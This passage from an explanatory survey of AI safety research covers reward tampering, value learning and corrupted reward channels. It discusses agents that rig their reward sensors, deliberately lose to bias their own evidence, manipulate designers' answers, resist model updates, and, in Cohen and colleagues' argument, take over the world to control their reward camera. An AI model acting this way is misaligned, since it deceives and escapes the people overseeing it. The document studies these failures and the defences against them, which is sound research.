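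De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, the second cell matched the old second, and the fourth matched the old third. The middle cell matched the old second and third about equally. The agent's new goal is therefore to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

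The goal in this test is easy to translate. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same table would give the second cell of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, a value that no designer chose. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was not practical for large models.

Kosoy's rewards avoid the crisis by referring to the result of an experiment, which means the same thing in every model. A designer who states a goal in terms of one model would still have to turn that goal into an experiment. Kosoy suggests looking for the simplest reward of this kind that agrees with the original goal wherever the original model applies, but leaves the details to future research.

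Everitt and colleagues examined how changing the model affects the agent's incentives. They call Hibbard's approach belief-based reward. At each step, the reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses for prediction. The belief state could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Suppose one unit of the robot's network tracks the number of diamonds, and the reward depends on that unit. If further training makes the unit track lamps instead, the robot will start collecting lamps.

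Whether the robot resists the training depends on how it plans. A robot that foresees how its later self will act may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, because a later self that collects lamps will bring fewer diamonds. But it could accept the new model if somebody updated the reward function to match. Everitt and colleagues argue that a robot has no instrumental goal to influence its model if it plans as though it will always choose its actions with its present model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second robot will let engineers improve its model, but it may end up collecting lamps if they forget to update the reward function.

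Belief-based rewards solve the problem of observation tampering only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could seek out belief states that the function misreads. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, but trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent can then see the real diamonds again, so keeping track of them helps a model predict later observations. If a fake could never be removed, keeping track of the real diamonds would help less.

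In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard notes a related inconsistency in his own design. The agent's utility function is defined to change as its model improves, but the agent chooses its actions as if the function will stay the same. His later "self-modeling agent" learns to predict the values that its changing procedure will compute, and plans with the predicted values.

### Do different models share their variables?

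Designers would find it easier to match a goal to a learned model if every good model of a room had to contain the diamonds. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that something like this is true under a certain condition. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. The models make the same predictions but may use different hidden variables. Once you know either model's hidden variable, knowing one observation doesn't help predict the other. Bob's variable, whatever it is, is guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if hers can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

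Temperature is their standard example. You can determine the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give you no information about a distant one. Bob's variable must account for whatever the two chunks have in common, so it must contain the temperature. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ as his hidden variable, and Alice's would then have to be something that X₁ determines. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is also approximate.

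Suppose the diamond robot's two observations are images from cameras in opposite corners. If the number of diamonds can be determined from each image alone, then any hidden variable that accounts for the agreement between the images must determine that number. A designer would therefore have good reason to expect the robot's model to contain it. But if a stranger may have hung matching photographs in front of both lenses, the number of real diamonds can't be determined from either image, and the theorem applies only to the apparent number.

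Wentworth and Lorell note that such variables don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticises the work on natural latents for giving too few concrete examples and connecting them only loosely to the mathematics.

Another approach, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), recovers an environment's true dynamics from the choices of an agent that can achieve many different goals. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when each goal is a sequence of n sub-goals, even for agents that usually fail. The agent's competence implies the recovered model, but the agent may not represent that model internally. *Math for AI safety* also asks whose variables the model uses, and calls natural latents a first answer. A designer who wants to define a goal in terms of the agent's own variables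 still has to find them.

Finding a variable in a trained language model doesn't guarantee that it can be controlled. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break a network's activity down into features. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing a single feature often affected several concepts. A feature that rises and falls with the number of diamonds may therefore be a poor basis for a goal about diamonds.

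In *OPINE-World* (2026), the agent writes its model in a readable form, which makes the search unnecessary. The agent plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to discover the rules. It keeps a list of objects with their types and properties, a program for how they change, and a separate program for the reward. It plans by running the two programs forward. A designer could attach a goal to a named object in a model like this. But the reward program is the agent's own hypothesis about what the game rewards, so the system doesn't test whether a description written beforehand would match anything in the agent's model.

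### Does the agent value the world or its model?

Hibbard says explicitly that utility in his first example depends on the variable r in the agent's model, not on the actual r, and that computing utility from the actual environment is impossible. A critic could reply that the agent still cares only about an internal signal, with its model replacing the reward that a reinforcement learner cares about.

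Whether the critic is right depends on how the agent scores plans that would change its own beliefs. Suppose the robot can either spend the day fetching diamonds or edit its stored model so that by evening it is convinced the room holds ten diamonds.

| Plan | Diamonds this evening, according to its present model | Diamonds it will believe in this evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch diamonds | 5 | 5 |
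| Edit the model | 0 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the right-hand column values its own beliefs, so it will edit the model. A robot that maximises the left-hand column uses its model to judge plans, but it ranks them by the number of diamonds. In Hibbard's equations the agent can't edit its model, because λ(h) is a mathematical function of the history and no action can alter that function. A real robot stores its model in memory it may be able to edit, so its builders have to make sure it scores plans by the left-hand column.

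A harder version of the objection concerns what the variables in a model refer to. In his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth notes that people want others to be happy and not merely to look happy, but they have to infer whether someone is happy, and they may be wrong about what exists. If an AI learns from how people rank pictures of possible worlds, it may conclude that they mind massacres only when the news reports them. It would be better for the AI to serve what people actually value, but somebody might value the happiness of ghosts, and nothing in the world could count as satisfying that value.

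On this view, a goal stated in terms of a model's variables is about the world only if those variables correspond to something in it. Wentworth thinks many do. Even an alien could recognise trees as a pattern, for instance, because examining one tree helps to predict others. If the robot's diamond variable corresponds to diamonds in the same way, its goal is about the world, even though the robot can miscount them.

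Hibbard accepts that his agents need an accurate model, and replies that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer when the mistake leads to false predictions, because an agent that survives can learn from them. It doesn't cover mistakes in matching the goal to the model. Suppose the matching algorithm ties the word "diamond" to a variable for anything that glitters. The robot might fill the room with cut glass, know that it was glass, and predict every camera image correctly, so no observation would give it a reason to correct its goal.

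## Can an agent learn what to value from reward without seeking the reward itself?

Hibbard's agent needs somebody to describe its goal before it starts. In 2016 Everitt and Hutter proposed that an agent could instead infer its goal from the rewards it receives. If people send the diamond robot high numbers when the room holds diamonds and low numbers when it doesn't, those numbers are evidence that they want diamonds. The robot could then use reward to learn what people want instead of seeking it for its own sake, just as a doctor uses a thermometer reading to learn about a patient.

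### Why a learner might tamper with its evidence

Dewey's value learner is a robot that gives a probability of 0.5 each to its designers wanting diamonds and wanting rubies. It can fetch ten diamonds straight away, or ask which stones they want and then fetch nine. It asks only because Dewey's formula scores a plan using the beliefs the robot will have after it hears the answer. If the formula used the robot's present beliefs, the nine stones would be worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, less than the 5 it expects from fetching ten diamonds straight away, so it would never ask.

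An agent therefore has a reason to learn only if it scores plans by its later beliefs. But it may then gain by influencing those beliefs. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this as a conflict between learning future values and following present ones, which gives agents a motive to manipulate how they acquire values. If rubies are much easier to find than diamonds, the robot would gain by becoming convinced that its designers want rubies.

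Dewey thought that a sound reasoner couldn't do this on purpose. As *Value learners & wireheading* reports, he remarked that if the probabilities over utility functions are well behaved, an agent can't deliberately act to make one of them more probable. The reason is that an agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have after seeing the evidence:

P(U) = Σ P(evidence) · P(U | evidence)

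This holds only if the agent uses the same beliefs to predict the evidence and to interpret it. In Dewey's formula, the agent predicts with P₁ and interprets with P₂, and a designer could easily supply two that are inconsistent.

Suppose the robot thinks its designers are equally likely to want rubies or diamonds, and it can ask them a leading question. Designers who want rubies always answer "rubies", and designers who want diamonds also answer "rubies" 80% of the time. The robot therefore expects to hear "rubies" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it interprets the answer with the same beliefs, hearing "rubies" raises the probability that the designers want rubies only to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, while hearing "diamonds" lowers it to 0. The average is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before the question. But if P₂ assigns probability 1 to whichever gem the designers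 name, the average is 0.9, and a robot that would rather look for rubies has a reason to ask the leading question.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter worked out what happens when the evidence is a reward. Their agent takes one action and receives one reward, and the model has four parts:

- The **true utility function** u* scores each state s by how good it is. The agent doesn't know u*.
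- The **inner reward** u*(s) is the number that a judge, who may be a person or a program, sends on seeing the state.
- The **delusion function** d is, as before, whatever the agent has done to its reward sensor.
- The **observed reward** r = d(u*(s)) is the number that reaches the agent.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. The agent uses B to predict states and rewards. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. C is about utility. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of all the candidate utility functions that give state s the value r.

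When a reward arrives, the agent discards every candidate that gives the state a different value, and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. It ought to compare the candidates with the inner reward, but it never sees that number, so it uses the observed reward instead. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where the sum covers every state, reward and candidate utility function.

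This agent turns out to be a reward-signal maximiser. To see why, take the sum over u first. Once the agent has observed r in state s, every remaining candidate has u(s) = r. An average of numbers that all equal r is r, so

Σ C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r

and therefore

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

which is the expected reward. All the candidates score states, and the agent treats reward only as evidence about them, but it makes the same choices as an agent that wants nothing except reward. Because it takes every reward at face value, a forged reward counts as proof that the state is good.

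### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and can also set its sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| | Probability | Neutral position | The program loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, the true one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program plays for the neutral position, it gets 0 under both functions. It could instead lose and rig the sensor to always report 1. Only u₂ gives a loss the value 1, so the program would then be certain that u₂ was right. The value of this plan is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, so the program loses on purpose. It arranges its evidence to support the utility function it considers less likely, because that function is easier to satisfy.

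The trick works only if the program loses. Neither function assigns a 1 to the neutral position, so a forged 1 there would not support either one.

### The consistency constraint

B and C disagree about the rigged sensor, and Everitt and Hutter use the disagreement to rule out tampering. These are the probabilities of each reward after a loss:

| | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
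| According to B, with the sensor intact | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| According to B, with the sensor stuck at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constraint allows an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The designers only need to be able to query the agent's probabilities. They don't have to list forbidden tricks or find the sensor in the agent's model of the world.

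Everitt and Hutter's main theorem says that for every permitted action

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

Reward has dropped out, and the agent ranks actions by the states they lead to, scored by its present beliefs about utility. To prove this, write C(r | s, u) for a number that is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the average belief in u after the reward is

Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

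where the sum is over r. The constraint makes B(r | s) equal to C(r | s), so the two cancel. Each u gives the state exactly one value, so C(r | s, u) adds up to 1 and only C(u) is left.

In the chess example, the neutral position is now worth 0 and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so losing is no longer the better option for the program.

The constrained agent can still learn. The proof shows only that its belief won't change on average. Everitt and Hutter adapted this condition from Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics. They compare it to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

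The theorem removes a motive for tampering but does not rule tampering out. Everitt and Hutter say that a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 would pass the test in the chess example. By their definition, it passes only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. After a loss, a swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3, whereas C assigns that reward a probability of only 1/3. But if the two utility functions were equally likely, the swap would pass after a loss too, and the program would then learn the opposite of the truth from the reward. The program expects to gain nothing by this, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with no motive to tamper won't do so, since tampering usually takes effort.

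The theorem also allows utility functions that depend on the sensor itself. An agent that gave such functions enough weight might rig its sensor, so the designers still need the earlier condition that utility does not depend on the sensor.

### A test with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: intact, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. An agent could move to any state.

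The reward-signal maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained learner first had to find a C, its probabilities for the ten utility functions, that agreed with B, its probabilities for the rewards in each state. Everitt and Hutter identified two states for it in which the sensor was intact. In such a state, the probability of each reward must equal the total probability of the utility functions that give the state that value. Each state therefore supplies seven equations, one for each possible reward. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover all ten unknown probabilities almost exactly. Under most settings, the only actions that then passed the consistency test left the sensor intact.

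The simulation confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions ask a lot of a designer:

- The agent acts only once.
- The designer knows of some states in which the sensor is certainly intact. This is the easiest to arrange, since engineers could run the agent under supervision.
- Some C over the candidates matches B in every state where the sensor is intact, including states that nobody has tested. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much harm an approximate match would do.
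- At least one action passes the test.

They note that agents that learn from people's actions or advice instead of reward have the same problem, since these agents can also alter what they see so that the evidence points to an easier goal. They expect that the constraint could be adapted to such agents.

### Learning over many steps

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) extended the constraint to agents that keep acting and learning. In this setting, people supply training data as the agent works, and a component called the reward predictor uses it to estimate the right reward function.

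An agent can score plans using only the data it has received so far. This removes the direct motive to corrupt later data, but it makes the agent ignore corrections it expects. Suppose the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward predictor hasn't learned this yet. The agent will steal until somebody corrects it. An agent that scores plans with the data it expects to have later may never start stealing, because it anticipates the correction, but it may also plan to feed the predictor false data.

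To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter propose a corruption test. For every candidate reward function, the agent compares the probability the predictor assigns to it now with the probability the agent expects the predictor to assign to it after the plan. The agent may follow the plan only if the two are equal for every candidate. Asking the leading question about rubies would fail the test if the predictor treated answers as accurate, because the predictor now assigns rubies a probability of 0.5 and the agent expects this to average 0.9 afterwards.

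They prove that an agent restricted in this way has no direct incentive to corrupt its data, meaning it is indifferent between two plans that differ only in the data they produce. The proof requires a stricter version of the test, in which the beliefs match for every possible sequence of actions and observations, not just on average.

The test can also forbid honest learning. Suppose the robot knows that its designers will say "diamonds" if it asks them a fair question, while the reward predictor still gives diamonds a probability of 0.5. The robot then expects the fair question to raise that probability to 1, so the question fails the test. Everitt and Hutter warn that if an agent can perfectly predict what the predictor will learn, there may be no plan that passes. They suggest comparing the plan with what the predictor would learn under some default plan, which partly helps.

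An agent with a single set of beliefs doesn't need the test, because the law Dewey relied on ensures that every plan passes. But that agent has to reason about the world and its goal together, which often takes too much computation.

### Learning that an agent cannot influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, asked what a learning process must be like if an agent is to have no way of steering it. In their main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and settles the matter by asking one parent. If the answer is "banker", the child will earn a reward of 10, and if it is "doctor", a reward of 1. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it believes its parents will say:

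- **Riggable.** The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.
- **Unriggable but influenceable.** The parents' answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". The chance of each career is one half whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the matter.
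- **Uninfluenceable.** The parents certainly agree, though the child doesn't know on what. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function R after a history h is

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum covers every possible environment μ. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which environment it is in, and the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions.

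*Reward function learning the learning process* requires of an unriggable process both that the agent's beliefs stay the same on average and that its present belief not depend on its policy. A child who knows both parents' answers and plans to ask its mother, who will say banking, could already regard banking as settled. Her answer wouldn't change the child's belief, but only because the plan to ask her had already fixed it.

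A riggable process can lead to bad choices. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father, even though asking her is worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. An agent with a riggable process will make such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

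An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip, and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the rule. Everitt and Hutter's swapped sensor becomes dangerous for the same reason once an agent can act on what it has learned from the sensor.

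Armstrong and colleagues also proved that any unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of environments. This offers limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may use strange reward functions. In the example of the child whose parents answer independently, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent process uses one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which neither parent recommended.

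### Careers on a grid

The same researchers used Q-learning to train agents on a small grid. Money is one square north of the start, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career recommended by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it stays evenly split between the two careers. They compared it with an agent that goes by what the mother would say if asked, which they treated as the correct answer.

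| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own standard | Its true score | The other agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent and evenly split | Visits the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

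In the first row, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows, because the answer counts only once the mother has given it. In the second row, it avoids asking because it can count half the value of the money as long as nobody tells it to be a doctor. When the parents are certain to agree, both agents behave the same way and score 5.2.

### What would have happened otherwise

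The better agent in that experiment used a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write a function that is easy to maximise and put it there itself. The method instead has the agent maximise the function that somebody would have put there if the agent had never been switched on. The agent learns nothing about that function by writing its own.

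*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies this to a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot gives everybody a wristband to earn more reward at the bar. The designers can stop this by making the reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

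But relying on what would have happened has drawbacks. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report points out that the agent can't use the data it actually receives to settle its goal, so it can't ask for information it lacks and depends on the imagined course of events having produced it. Designers also lose the ability to change the agent's goal while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify during that time will almost certainly be riggable, since an agent that can influence those people can influence the process. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether an agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. Many agents that listen to live feedback would, unlike the envelope agent.

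Everitt and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, in which the agent pursues the intended reward function directly and uses what people tell it as evidence about that function. In one version of their grid, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. A reward-signal maximiser changes the settings itself so that both rocks and diamonds give reward. If the direct learner knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

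If the information people give such an agent affects neither the state nor the reward directly and reveals only what people want, the agent's only possible reason to influence that information is to make it more useful. Even then, the agent might interrogate its user by force to get better information.

The direct learner also needs a model of how people's wishes relate to what they say and do. It can't learn this model from experience, because it never observes the intended reward and so has nothing to compare the evidence with. The designer has to supply the model, for instance by assuming that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. That assumption doesn't cover data that the agent has tampered with, and if it is wrong in other ways, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

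## Can any amount of reward data show that reward stands for something else?

An agent that learns its goal from what people tell it needs to know how their messages relate to their wishes. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal can never distinguish a message from the thing in the world that the message is about. Suppose people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

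### A box and a camera

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an imaginary box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number in the camera's image. The box's number is always correct, so any problem that follows is not due to a poor measure of goodness.

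The agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. Its reward could be the number that the box displays (the box hypothesis) or the number that the camera records (the camera hypothesis). These numbers have always been the same, so both hypotheses fit every reward so far, and more days of ordinary operation won't help the agent tell which is correct.

An experiment can show whether reward is the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. Suppose the box displays 0.3, and the agent holds a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3 and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because its reward is read from the camera's image. That refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number in the image.

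Some arithmetic shows when the experiment is worth running. Say that ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, the agent has N steps left, and it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p. The test costs it one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, it can then show the camera a 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise it goes back to work. Testing is therefore worth at least

(N − 1) · [p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.6]

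whereas working without testing is worth 0.6N. Testing is better if

N > 1 + 1.5/p

An agent should run the test if it has more than 16 steps left when p = 0.1, or more than 1.5 billion when p is one in a billion.

### What the agent can conclude from the paper

The experiment refutes a claim about which number the agent receives. It doesn't settle whether the number on the box is what matters, because the agent could also suppose that the camera relays that number imperfectly.

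| Hypothesis | Reward it predicts in the test | What to maximise if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is the number on the box | 0.3 | the number on the box |
| The reward is the number the camera sees, and that number is the goal | 0.9 | the number the camera sees |
| The reward is the number the camera sees, but the goal is the number on the box | 0.9 | the number on the box |

The two hypotheses that survive the test also predict the same reward in every other experiment. A reward-signal maximiser doesn't need to choose between them, because each plan has the same expected reward under both, and it will hold up the paper either way. An agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal has to decide which hypothesis to believe, and its decision will depend on how plausible it found each one before it received any rewards. The argument shows that the data are consistent with the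 wrong conclusion, but not that this agent will reach it.

### Six assumptions

Cohen goes through the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. It rests on six assumptions about a very advanced agent:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
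3. It doesn't start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Running the experiment costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world.
6. It can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment and to the agent's interest in the camera. The last two are needed only to claim that this would be a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to use all the energy it can get to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere, which would leave none for growing food. Someone who thinks people could always stop such an agent can still accept that it would want to control the camera.

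Assumption 3 is the easiest to doubt, and Cohen says that it holds for some agents and not for others. He thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than "a computer on a planet is simulating a chess game, and my reward depends on what the computer records." If the agent weights hypotheses as AIXI does, each extra bit of description halves the weight. A camera hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and the agent in the example above would test it if it had more than about 1,500 steps left. A hypothesis a thousand bits longer would never be worth testing. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers has to describe them in its model anyway, so the camera hypothesis needs little extra description.

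One interviewer suggested holding up pieces of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this also requires a signal, such as a button. The agent can then suppose that its reward is the number the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button, which again fits all the data. Each such measure makes the camera hypothesis more complicated but leaves the box hypothesis unchanged. Enough of them might make assumption 3 false, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

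Assumption 1 conflicts with the view in Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which is about training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Turner was not replying to this argument, but the interviewers raised the objection with Cohen. He answered that an agent playing an unfamiliar video game must find out what counts as success, and can do so only from something it observes, such as the score. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen wrote that advanced agents would fail at certain tasks unless they tested rival models of which events lead to reinforcement. This argument is persuasive for agents that must learn new goals as they work, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a system that does one familiar task.

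### Agents that might leave the camera alone

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem: myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. Cohen gave his opinion of each in the interview.

A myopic agent maximises only its next few rewards. It has little reason to experiment, because an experiment would use up many of the steps it plans for. With five steps left, the agent in the example above would run the test only if p were over 0.375. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent planning one hour ahead would be dangerous, provided it can't interfere with the signal that ends the hour. He has also proposed sealing an agent in a room with a human operator and having it count only the rewards it gets before the door opens. The agent might still manipulate the operator for reward, but it would have no reason to influence what the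 operator did after leaving. The drawback is that other people would benefit only from what the operator had understood.

Cohen would prefer that developers use only imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an egregious error. He acknowledges that some safety researchers disagree. Developers will also want systems that do better than the people they copy.

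Quantilisation is a compromise between imitating and maximising. A quantiliser imitates people only at their best, for instance in the top tenth of their usual performance. Cohen thinks even the top trillionth could be safe if the imitation were exact. But an imitator that is unsure what a person would do might give a one-in-a-million chance to a plan that no person would carry out. A quantiliser that picks from the top trillionth could then choose that plan, and would in effect be maximising. Cohen suggests an imitator that considers only actions it is confident a person might take, and otherwise asks for a demonstration.

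A risk-averse agent can judge each plan by the least favourable of the models it finds plausible. If a plan is unlike anything tried before, at least one of those models will probably predict a bad result, so the agent avoids the plan. When every option looks bad, a human mentor acts in the agent's place. In Cohen's theoretical version, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. How much more it can earn depends on how pessimistic it is, and too little pessimism would remove the protection. Cohen was encouraged by Rambo, a system by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes that trains a policy to maximise reward while training a model of the environment to minimise that reward and still fit the past data.

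Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the reward with observations of what people do, from which the agent infers their goal. The same ambiguity arises here, because the agent could suppose that people act to bring about good things, or that they act so that human-like actions will be entered into its machine. On the second hypothesis, it would seize the machine and enter such actions itself. Cohen thinks agents may initially find this hypothesis a little less plausible than the camera hypothesis, but he expects much the same trouble.

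### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already studied a similar problem mathematically. Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process adds one thing to the usual model. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward = C(s, R(s))

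In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C gives 1 whatever the true reward is, and elsewhere it might leave the reward unchanged. The agent always knows which state it is in but never sees the true reward. Rewards here can be wrong, not just missing as in the monitored problems described earlier.

Like Kosoy, they score an agent by its regret, here measured in true reward. Suppose the diamond robot can stay in a full room, where it receives a reward of 1, or in an empty room, where it receives 0. In an honest world, those rewards are correct. In a reversed world, people want the room empty, so the true reward is 0 in the full room and 1 in the empty one, but the program sends the same rewards as before. A robot that spends a fraction x of its time in the full room has an average regret of 1 − x in the honest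 world and x in the reversed one. Its inputs are the same in both worlds, so it can't choose a different x for each, and in one of them its regret is at least ½.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any such environment. For every world with functions R and C, there is a mirror world with

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The agent observes the same rewards in both. Whatever it does for t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. Let M be the most that any agent could earn in the original world and m the least. The most that any agent could earn in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's two regrets add up to

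M + (t − m) − t = M − m

So at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible agent in the original world, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The theorem assumes that every R and every C is possible, and it bounds only the worst case. An agent that starts out believing reversed worlds are rare will do well in a world that isn't reversed, but it can't have learned that belief from its rewards. Everitt and colleagues summarize the result as showing that no agent can outperform a random one, which is slightly too strong. If nine of the robot's ten actions lead to the empty room, acting at random gives a regret of 0.9 when the full room is the good one. A robot that divided its time equally between the two rooms would never have a regret above 0.5.

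Limiting the corruption doesn't by itself solve the problem. Ten rooms might show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with at most two of the readings wrong. A reward-signal maximiser settles in the room that shows 1. If that room is really worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 is worth 1, the maximiser loses 0.9 at every step. An agent that uses the readings only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it must also settle in some room and can't check which readings are wrong. With n rooms, the loss can reach 1 − 1/n per step. This is again the worst case, and an agent that uses reward as evidence may do well on average if such swaps are rare.

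### Checking one report against another

In the ten rooms, the agent learns about each room only while standing in it, so if a room's sensor inflates the reward, no other reading ever contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, the household robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good.

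Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one gives corrupt readings.

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | state 1 is worth 0 | state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would require both readings to be wrong. With decoupled feedback, it receives the same report from both states, and the report must be correct because at least one of the states reports correctly.

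In general, suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe that state's reward from a state it knows to be safe, such as the laboratory.
- It can observe that reward from more than 2q states. If q is 3, seven reports are enough, because at least four of them are right and agree.

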